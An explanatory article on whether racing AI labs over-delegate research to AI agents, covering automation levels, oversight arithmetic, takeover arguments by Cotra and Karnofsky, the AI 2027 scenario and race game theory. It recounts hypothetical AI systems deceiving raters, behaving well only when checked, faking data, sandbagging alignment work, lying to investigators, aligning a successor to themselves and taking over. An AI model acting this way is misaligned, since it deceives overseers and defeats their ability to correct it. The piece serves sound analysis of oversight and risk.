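# Competitive pressure and the delegation of AI research to AI agents

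## What it means to hand AI research to AI agents

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. People did almost all of it until the mid-2020s. Since then, frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), have passed a growing share of it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to safely build an automated AI researcher. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company announced in September 2026 that it had reached an intermediate target, a "research intern" that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, and was working toward the full researcher by March 2028.

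Delegation here means giving an agent work to carry out, with or without human checks along the way. Research autonomy is how far an agent chooses and carries out research steps without a human deciding or approving them. A lab that sets every task and reads every result may delegate a lot of work while granting very little autonomy.

### The steps of AI research

Suppose a lab wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. Someone first chooses a question, such as whether more worked solutions in the training data would help. Someone then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models, one with the extra data and one without. Someone writes the code, runs the training and judges whether the difference between the two models is real. Finally, someone decides whether to scale the idea up, which means using scarce computing power to try it in a full-sized model.

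Researchers divide this cycle in slightly different ways. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, separates the tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, allocating computing power) from those of research engineers (writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments from crashing). The split matters because automation has not reached both kinds of work equally. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) already considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

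Agents still take on the most work in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude can work on underspecified engineering problems, with people supplying the goal but no longer needing to supply the method. In one example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. Large training runs can be harder to look after than this example suggests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring them involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that data on how well AI helps with this remain limited.

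Agents can also design experiments and produce the material for them. One lab employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Labs already use language models at very large scale to grade answers and filter training data, as Toner and colleagues describe. An agent can also chart the results of a hundred runs and look for patterns, but Anthropic says people still have the advantage in judging "which results to trust," which problems matter, and when to abandon an approach.

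The evidence on choosing questions is thinner and harder to interpret. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various models the work so far, and asked them for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that models are improving at this kind of judgment, but it is poor evidence that they have matched the researchers. It also covers only the next step within an investigation,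 which is a smaller decision than what a lab should investigate or which result deserves a full-sized training run.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

Terms like "AI-assisted" cover everything from a spelling check to an unsupervised project. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is more exact. It lists more than sixty tasks in frontier AI research and rates how much current AI automates each one, from AL0 to AL5 (AL stands for "automation level"). Epoch AI modeled its list on O*NET, the US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The tasks fall under six headings, which Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

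An example is a data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects text, cleans it and feeds it to a training run. One night the pipeline stops because an outside supplier has renamed a field in its files.

| Level | What AI contributes | Repairing the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs, finds the renamed field, rewrites the code that reads it and restarts the job. |
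| AL1 | An occasional convenience | The engineer does the same work, but asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means. |
| AL2 | Real help with parts of the task | The engineer finds the fault, asks a model to draft the new code and reads every line of the draft. |
| AL3 | Large chunks, under close direction | An agent searches the logs and writes the repair. The engineer picks which explanation to pursue, decides what to do with half-processed records and fits the pieces together. |
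| AL4 | Most of the task, from a general request | The engineer asks the agent to get the pipeline running again. The agent finds the cause, then writes and tests a repair. The engineer supervises and approves the result. |
| AL5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent picks up the alert at 2 a.m., repairs the code and restarts the job. Nobody looks at the repair. |

Between AL3 and AL4, the engineer goes from directing the work to mostly judging it. At AL5, the engineer no longer judges it either. If the agent gets the pipeline running by silently discarding every record it cannot read, an engineer who must approve the repair has a chance to notice and refuse. If no one has to approve it, the model trains on whatever is left.

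Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a real case close to this example, in which agents investigate failures in the automated systems that test and release the company's software. One agent sends out several others to search logs, code and the state of the computing cluster, then combines their findings. By the time an alert has become an incident, the agents have often prepared a hypothesis with supporting evidence for staff to review. The diagnosis is at roughly AL4 on Epoch AI's scale.

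Epoch AI itself calls the ratings quite subjective. Each rating also applies to a single task, so a lab may be at AL5 for restarting failed jobs and at AL1 for deciding which model to train next. Averaging the ratings across tasks would hide the differences that matter for safety.

### Autonomy has more than one dimension

Two agents at the same level can hold very different amounts of power. One difference is the length of the task. An agent that works for ten minutes between human decisions can go only so far wrong, while one that works for two days may have built forty further steps on an early mistake. The length of software task that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, by Anthropic's account. (Those figures mark where a model succeeds half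 the time, so they indicate what a lab could attempt to delegate and not what it could safely leave alone.)

The pipeline agent's access can also vary. It might have permission only to read logs, or to change code, or to change the training data itself. Chan and colleagues recommend that labs track these permissions, and consider this one of the easier measurements to start with.

Delegation also varies in how much of the work someone reviews. A lab may check every change, a random sample, or only what an automated monitor flags. Delegation tends to weaken review as a safeguard, because agents produce work faster than people can read it. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

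The last dimension is who sets the direction, which can vary independently of the others. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but AI agents had a great deal of autonomy over method. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another over 800 cumulative hours. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

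### When delegation becomes over-delegation

Over-delegation means giving agents more autonomy than their oversight and the evidence of their reliability can justify. It depends on what a lab knew when it delegated, so a lab that gets good results from an untested agent by luck has still over-delegated. A lab may not have over-delegated if its agent failed after careful checks.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They call the oversight a process needs "oversight demand", and the difference between that and the oversight people actually achieve the "oversight gap". Oversight capacity is different from achieved oversight, because a lab may have reviewers and monitoring tools but choose not to use them, to save money or time.

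A rough calculation makes the idea concrete. Let *n* be the number of consequential actions an agent takes, *p* the highest error rate that the evidence cannot rule out, *d* the chance that a check catches an error before it does damage, and *h* the harm from an error that slips through. The expected harm that the lab cannot rule out is then

*n* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*

and the lab has over-delegated if this exceeds what it could defend accepting. Only checks that actually take place count toward *d*.

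An agent might run 200 small experiments overnight in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no connection to the internet or the lab's other systems. If its error rate is 10%, which the evidence cannot rule out, and a researcher's review the next morning catches half the errors, about ten misleading results remain. Each wastes some computing power and perhaps a few days of someone's attention, and the lab can rerun anything promising before building on it. So nobody needs to watch the agent through the night, and AL5 is defensible for those hours. This conclusion depends on the sandbox being closed, because *h* is no longer small if the agent can reach other systems.

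Suppose the same agent now edits the training data for its successor, the model that the lab will train next, and the lab has checked 300 of the agent's earlier edits and found no fault. A standard statistical rule of thumb is that after *N* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. In this case that is 1%, so if the agent makes another 10,000 edits, the lab cannot rule out a hundred bad ones. They would be hard to find among a vast number of documents, their effects might appear only after an expensive training run, and the successor might later prepare the data for the model after it.

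The statistical rule also assumes that the 300 checked edits resemble the rest. That assumption fails if the agent is misaligned (it pursues aims its developers did not intend) and behaves well only where it expects a check. A newsletter post with the same title as Chan and colleagues' paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later models. Letting the agent edit the data unsupervised would therefore be over-delegation on this evidence, even though the agent is as skilled as it was in the sandbox. Stronger checks could change that. The lab could keep the old data, train small models on both versions, compare how they behave, and have people read a sample of edits chosen so that the agent cannot predict which ones will be read.

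The weak point of the test is its threshold for acceptable risk. A lab may accept a risk that its neighbors would not, partly because some of the harm would fall on others and so does not enter the lab's own calculation. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at changes in oversight demand instead of its absolute level. Similarly, if a lab gives an agent more autonomy on a task without more evidence of reliability or more checking, the case that it is over-delegating gets stronger, whatever threshold one prefers.

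### Why takeover scenarios depend on this step

The scenarios that worry researchers most involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this must not happen without human oversight. An AI system trying to gain power from outside a lab would have to break in, steal credentials and find computing power to run on, but an agent working as a researcher already has access, credentials and computing power because its developers granted them for its job. Toner and colleagues warn that with less human oversight, misaligned agents could turn the research process toward their own goals, a danger they describe as speculative but serious.

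### Three questions and three positions

Much of the argument over delegation conflates three questions: whether research autonomy is rising fast, whether it exceeds what the evidence and oversight can support, and whether competition between labs is the reason. Autonomy could rise quickly and remain justified if reliability and checking improve just as quickly. It could also be excessive for reasons that have little to do with rivals, such as overconfidence or the convenience of not reading the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now provides some data on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The first two measurements help show whether autonomy is rising fast and whether it is excessive, but it is much harder to tell from a lab's internal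 figures whether competition is the cause.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, think labs racing one another will quickly give agents more freedom than is prudent. Others disagree about the speed, because organizations absorb new technology slowly, however capable it is. A third group disagrees that labs will give agents too much freedom, because an unreliable agent does a lab more harm than good, which gives even a lab in a race a reason to hold back.

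## The argument that racing labs will hand over too much

An early version of this argument assumed that companies would race. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do science. People rate Alex's work on a wide range of tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns high ratings. Cotra concluded that a takeover by misaligned AI would be more likely than not if three assumptions held. The first, which she called "racing forward", is that companies keep training the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as models grow, until they can advance science on their own. The third is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most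 obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra thought the second assumption plausible enough to explore. She made the other two to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, "not because I believe they are true", so the essay is not evidence that labs race.

The argument still depends heavily on the assumption, because without it Magma could stop at a model that is useful but too weak to be dangerous. The assumption gives Magma a reason to train Alex to make creative long-term plans, then put hundreds of thousands of copies to work on research. The copies design better chips and better training software, so Magma can run more copies and smarter ones, which speed up the research further. Cotra compares Magma's researchers at this point to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge particular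 decisions, so they reward Alex for broad results such as rising profits. Magma loses control without anyone deciding to give it up, because the research moves too fast for people to check.

This can happen even if Magma isn't careless. Cotra expects ordinary safety training to fix most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or an agent that deletes a company's code. But Alex earns high ratings by looking good to people, and sometimes the best way to do that is to deceive them. It therefore behaves well wherever people can check. From this long record of safe behavior, Magma concludes that Alex will behave just as well when people can no longer follow its work.

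In a 2022 essay, Cotra was less optimistic than the many safety researchers who hoped that labs would push ahead until their models became dangerous and then slow down. She wrote that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and everyone else will feel at least some pressure to build it first. She thought the world could coordinate to be more careful, but only with a lot of preparation and some consensus about the danger. She stated this briefly as her opinion and left her reasons outside the essay's scope.

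### Why checking gets more expensive

By October 2025, the question had become more practical, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI systems to help make later AI systems safe, and each would have to decide how far to trust that work. In an interview recorded that month for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people would slow the lab down if they checked everything all the time, but if they did not, they would "hand the AIs the power to take over." To avoid both problems, people need to control and understand the systems well enough to rely on their output, and Cotra called working out how to do this a crucial step.

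Some simple arithmetic shows why checking everything becomes less attractive as agents improve. Suppose human review takes up a share *s* of a research project's original length, and agents do the rest *k* times faster than people did. The project then runs

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast as before. If review takes 10% of the time and agents double the speed of everything else, the lab works 1.8 times as fast as it used to. Dropping the review would raise that to 2.2, which may not seem worth the risk. If agents are fifty times as fast as people, the lab works about 8.5 times as fast with the review and 56 times as fast without it. The review takes the same number of hours in both cases, but the lab now gives up about 85% of its possible speed for it, compared with 18% before. A rival that skips the review gains by the same margin.

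The calculation leaves out the time that experiments take. If a training run occupies the computing cluster for a week, people can spend that week reading the code for the next run without delaying anything. The pressure to drop checks is therefore stronger when progress is limited by how fast the agents work than when it is limited by computing power.

Cotra made the same point without algebra. For progress to become extremely fast, she said, AI systems would have to do most of the management, approval and review as well as the research, because people can only work so quickly. She therefore wants labs to report the fraction of their pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. She expects companies to resist publishing the most informative figures, partly because rivals would learn from them.

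She also thinks that once AI has automated AI research, uncontrollably powerful systems could be a year or less away. Cotra would like labs to use that time to move AI labor from making AI smarter to protecting people from it, through alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons. But doing this alone would go against the leading company's narrow interest, because a competitor could catch up. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, noted in his summary that the companies say they will redirect AI labor in this way, but that none has made a quantitative commitment.

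This is only weak evidence that the labs would break their word. A lab might avoid naming a figure because it does not yet know the right one. But without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has kept its promise, and a promise like that is easy to drop when a rival is close. Cotra herself is fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to control the next. She also hopes a clear public alarm would give the labs a chance to slow down together.

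### *AI 2027*, decision by decision

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) turned the assumption of a race into a series of choices. They published the scenario in April 2025, after comments from more than a hundred people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose American competitors are three to nine months behind and whose main Chinese rival is DeepCent.

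OpenBrain first chooses, in late 2025, to concentrate on agents that speed up AI research, because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. The first of these models, Agent-1, often tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it has failed at a task. The safety staff cannot tell how deep its good behavior goes, since nobody can yet read a model's internal workings well enough. OpenBrain uses it for research anyway, and by early 2026 the company's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. This is hard to call over-delegation, because Agent-1 resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and people are still there to manage it.

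The next model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In January 2027 it is almost as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, but only about as good as a scientist in the bottom quarter or so of OpenBrain's staff at deciding what to study. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. DeepCent was about six months behind at the last count. OpenBrain decides not to release the model and puts thousands of copies to work on its own research. Withholding Agent-2 keeps it away from terrorists and criminals but does little about the danger of an escape, because the copies are still running inside the company. A month later Chinese spies steal the model, and officials in Washington become more convinced that they are in an arms race.

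The argument that labs will delegate too much becomes much stronger with Agent-3, in the spring of 2027, when OpenBrain gives its agents more freedom while losing much of its ability to check them. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, though bottlenecks elsewhere hold the overall gain in algorithmic progress to about four times. Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data. The rate falls as training goes on, which is the company's main evidence that the model is honest, but it could also mean that the model has become better at lying. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so the weaker Agent-2 helps to supervise it. Agent-3 also does much of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of English, so researchers can no longer simply read its thoughts. While DeepCent works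 to get the stolen Agent-2 running, OpenBrain's managers put the burden of proof on anyone who objects, and start using Agent-3 to help align its successor.

By June, most of the people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute anything useful. A quarter of a million copies of Agent-3 write, test and release code on their own, and the company makes about a year's algorithmic progress every month. Research would still slow by half without the best human researchers, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up. Managers gradually start taking Agent-3's advice on strategy too, because its short-term suggestions have turned out well. In August, DeepCent is two months behind. Chinese diplomats raise the possibility of an arms control treaty, and the Americans do not take it up.

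Agent-4 arrives in September. One copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 also runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that copies of it get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as though the noise had disrupted a deliberate effort to do those tasks badly. Tools that look for particular kinds of thought inside the model also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, though these tools have raised false alarms before. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even a less capable one. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is still only two months behind.

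Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and in response the US government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes, as a compromise, giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

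Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned, and it designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. By November, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent has grown to three months, and the Chinese leadership is offering large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders turn the offer down because they are winning. Earlier, they were afraid to stop because DeepCent was close behind, so the race gives them a reason to continue whether their lead is small or growing. The scenario ends with AI killing almost everyone in 2030.

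A scenario like this can show that each step leads plausibly to the next, but not how likely the whole sequence is. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that although the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, a vague forecast is more likely to come true than a specific one. The most useful part of *AI 2027* for this argument is its account of the decisions OpenBrain faces. At nearly every step, OpenBrain knows about a problem but has incomplete evidence for it, and waiting for better evidence would use up part of its lead.

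### The other ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending, which starts from the same evidence and the same two-month gap. This time the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 communicate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about their earlier research, and the copies tell contradictory lies. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries that it meant to use to align its successor to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

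In this ending, OpenBrain stops over-delegating and loses its lead. Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain gets ahead again only because the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it keeps over-delegating and settles for a safety method that everyone in the room thinks is likely to work.

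*AI 2027* does not depict racing as inevitable, since two members of a ten-person committee could change the ending by changing their votes. But it presents the race ending as the most plausible course, and the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point.

Their next scenario, *AI 2040*, has three closely matched labs instead of one clear leader. That makes caution harder for a lab acting alone, because it has no lead that would let it slow down without falling behind. It also means that confiscating the computing power of companies far behind would not solve the problem. The three labs have to slow down together, either voluntarily or because someone forces them to.

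### How careful people end up racing

The argument need not depend on labs having bad managers. OpenBrain's are fairly dismissive of the people who worry, but Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's who set out to relax the assumptions in her essay, described how more careful people could end up in the same place. In his *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, companies look for false, harmful or evasive responses and penalize their models for them, but some failures still get through. AI systems write up new algorithms with faked data that makes the algorithms look better than the old ones. People sometimes use these algorithms for a while before unexpected behavior leads them to investigate.

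Finding and fixing a problem of this kind can make people more confident, even though they don't know how many others they have missed. Stopping to look for more would be the careful choice if nobody else were building AI, but their rivals would keep going. People who believe they are more careful than their rivals can reasonably conclude that the world will be safer if they get to powerful AI first. Their rivals may reason the same way, and then all of them move faster than they would if they could trust the others to slow down. Game theorists have studied this pattern in formal models.

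One reader of Karnofsky's piece objected that it would be easier to prevent most such failures with hard-coded limits on what a model can output. Such limits could prevent some failures, such as an agent running a forbidden command, but they seem unlikely to prevent faked data, because invented results can look exactly like real ones. Someone has to rerun the experiment to tell them apart, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

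### The argument in seven premises

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Karnofsky tell different stories, but they rely on much the same premises.

1. AI agents become able to do most of the work of AI research. (Empirical.)
2. A lab makes faster progress if its agents work with fewer human checks, even after allowing for the errors that the checks would have caught. (Empirical.)
3. Each leading lab has a rival close enough that slowing down to check could cost it its position, or at least its leaders believe so. (Empirical.)
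4. When the lab has to decide how much autonomy to grant, the evidence about its agents' reliability and aims is ambiguous. (Empirical.)
5. Leaders who are afraid of losing to a rival, or who hope to beat one, respond to ambiguous evidence by granting more autonomy. (Empirical.)
6. No government or agreement between labs stops them. (Empirical.)
7. The autonomy they grant in this way is more than the evidence and the available oversight can justify. (Partly empirical and partly a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.)

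If all seven hold, racing labs over-delegate, and competition is part of the reason.

Only the last premise involves a value judgment. Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable should narrow as the possible harm grows, since few people would defend taking even a small chance of the outcome in *AI 2027*.

The second premise is easy to overlook because the stories make it look obvious. OpenBrain's agents are so capable that its research speeds up each time it gives them more autonomy. If real agents made enough mistakes, removing the checks on them would slow a lab down, and a race would give the lab a reason to restore the checks. People who think unreliable agents do a lab more harm than good reject this premise. Those who think organizations absorb technology slowly could accept all seven premises and still expect the process to take much longer than Kokotajlo does.

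Only the fifth premise makes competition a cause, and it may be the hardest to test, since an overconfident lab could make the same decision without any competition. Public statements about competition help somewhat. A lab's behavior when a rival catches up or falls behind would be more informative, although in *AI 2027* OpenBrain presses on in both situations.

The list does not include an AI takeover. For that to happen, the agents would also have to be, at a minimum, misaligned and capable enough to take advantage of the freedom they had gained. A lab could delegate too much and end up with nothing worse than a lot of unreliable research.

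### What the forecasters have changed since

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. When they published, 2027 was still their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person), but their medians were later. In July 2025 they revised their model for superhuman coders, which pushed its median back by a year and a half.

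Their forecasts then shortened again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo runs, gives his median for an "automated coder" as mid-2028, down from late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Another update later in 2026 shortened the group's forecasts slightly and put actual progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

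The same update also graded some of the scenario's predictions about the race, with mixed results. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would start merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and pour computing power into them. The update reports no sign of this and counts it as a miss. The scenario also predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, and by one measure the gap was about seven months. The third premise therefore looks reasonable about the size of the gap, but the national mobilization that drives the scenario's final vote has not happened.

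The group also now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its background documents had implied that the earlier dates allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but the forecasters had not thought much about such delays, and some had assumed there would be none. Because the new dates assume that nobody slows down, they do not support the fifth and sixth premises.

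Brendan, a forecaster who joined with this update, raised a doubt that bears on the second premise. He thought it plausible that models' poor judgment and misalignment would become the main obstacle to an automated coder. Models might keep getting better quickly at narrow technical tasks without becoming more trustworthy at the same pace, in which case the speedup from AI would slow down. Labs would then have a commercial reason to work on trustworthiness before they could hand over much more.

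### The proposal to delay superintelligence

In July 2026 the group recommended delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would build more powerful systems slowly instead of racing one another in secret. AI companies would also let outsiders check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

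The proposal is another scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The group calls the plan "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, though one it considers plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the story starts much like *AI 2027* and then has the United States make only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized an interview with Kokotajlo in August 2026, describe an economy that still roughly doubles every year while researchers spend about a decade on alignment.

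In the group's account, a lab that slows down alone loses its place and may make little difference to the overall risk. Plan A therefore tries to change the fourth and sixth premises, by making labs' work visible to outsiders and by getting governments to hold every lab to the same pace. *AI 2027* describes the same obstacle between governments. In its slowdown ending, China and the United States reach a deal in mid-2028, but their first discussions, in December 2027, fail because neither wants to be seen as giving in and neither is convinced that the technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty.

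Readers of the announcement raised that difficulty and others. One argued that controls on large data centers would not be enough, because researchers might publish a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. That reader wanted legal limits on sharing advances in AI. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, but said he was open to stricter measures if the political will existed. Another reader pointed out that if both governments secretly held a very efficient method, each could run superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge. A deal would then last only if both feared misalignment enough to refuse to run such systems even in secret.

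It is uncertain whether governments will try any of this. Kokotajlo told Axios that the intended audience would probably not listen. By the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare, he had revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

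## What formal models of a technology race show

Anyone who argues that racing labs delegate too much to AI agents has to explain why sensible people would take a risk they would rather avoid. Game theorists model this by specifying what each side can choose and what it gets from every combination of choices. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own. Such models can show what would have to be true for competition to make labs less careful, but they cannot show how real labs behave.

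### Two labs and one prize

In an invented example, two equally good labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each lab delegates research to its agents either cautiously, with human checks, or freely, with hardly any. If both make the same choice, each can expect half the prize. If only one delegates freely, it works faster and can expect 80, which leaves 20 for the other. Each lab that delegates freely also adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which both labs lose *L*.

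Suppose *L* is 200. A 5% chance of losing 200 costs 10 on average, which gives these payoffs:

| | Lab B is cautious | Lab B delegates freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is cautious** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **Lab A delegates freely** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B is cautious, A gets 70 by delegating freely and 50 by being cautious. If B delegates freely, A gets 30 by doing the same and 10 by being cautious. So A does better by delegating freely whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each ends up with 30 when both could have had 50, although neither has misjudged anything.

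A worse disaster would change their minds. Against a cautious rival, A compares 50 with 80 − 0.05*L*. Against a rival that delegates freely, it compares 20 − 0.05*L* with 50 − 0.10*L*. Either way, delegating freely wins A another 30 of the prize and costs it another 0.05*L*, so caution is better once

0.05*L* > 30, or *L* > 600.

The threshold is six times the whole prize. Yet free delegation lowers the two labs' combined payoff at any *L* above zero, because it only moves the prize from one to the other while adding danger for both. At *L* = 550, just below the threshold, both labs delegate freely and each expects to lose 5 on balance. If only one switched to caution, it would expect to lose 7.5.

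This conclusion depends on the prize being fixed. If faster research also increased the prize, some of the added risk might be worth taking for both labs, and free delegation would not always be a mistake.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real labs differ in ability and can choose intermediate levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

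A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is small, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping its precautions.

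The simplest case is the one where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that event the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

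or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, because they would probably lose if they were careful. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) when *µ* is less than *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) otherwise.

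If everyone knows everyone's capability, all that matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If it does, its payoff is at most *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal at

*s* = Δ/*e*,

so this is as safe as the leader can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *µ* is less than *e*. For larger *µ*, one has to add (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).

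Some numbers make the formulas easier to compare:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If they know only their own capability | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a larger role for capability each make the race safer in all three cases. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

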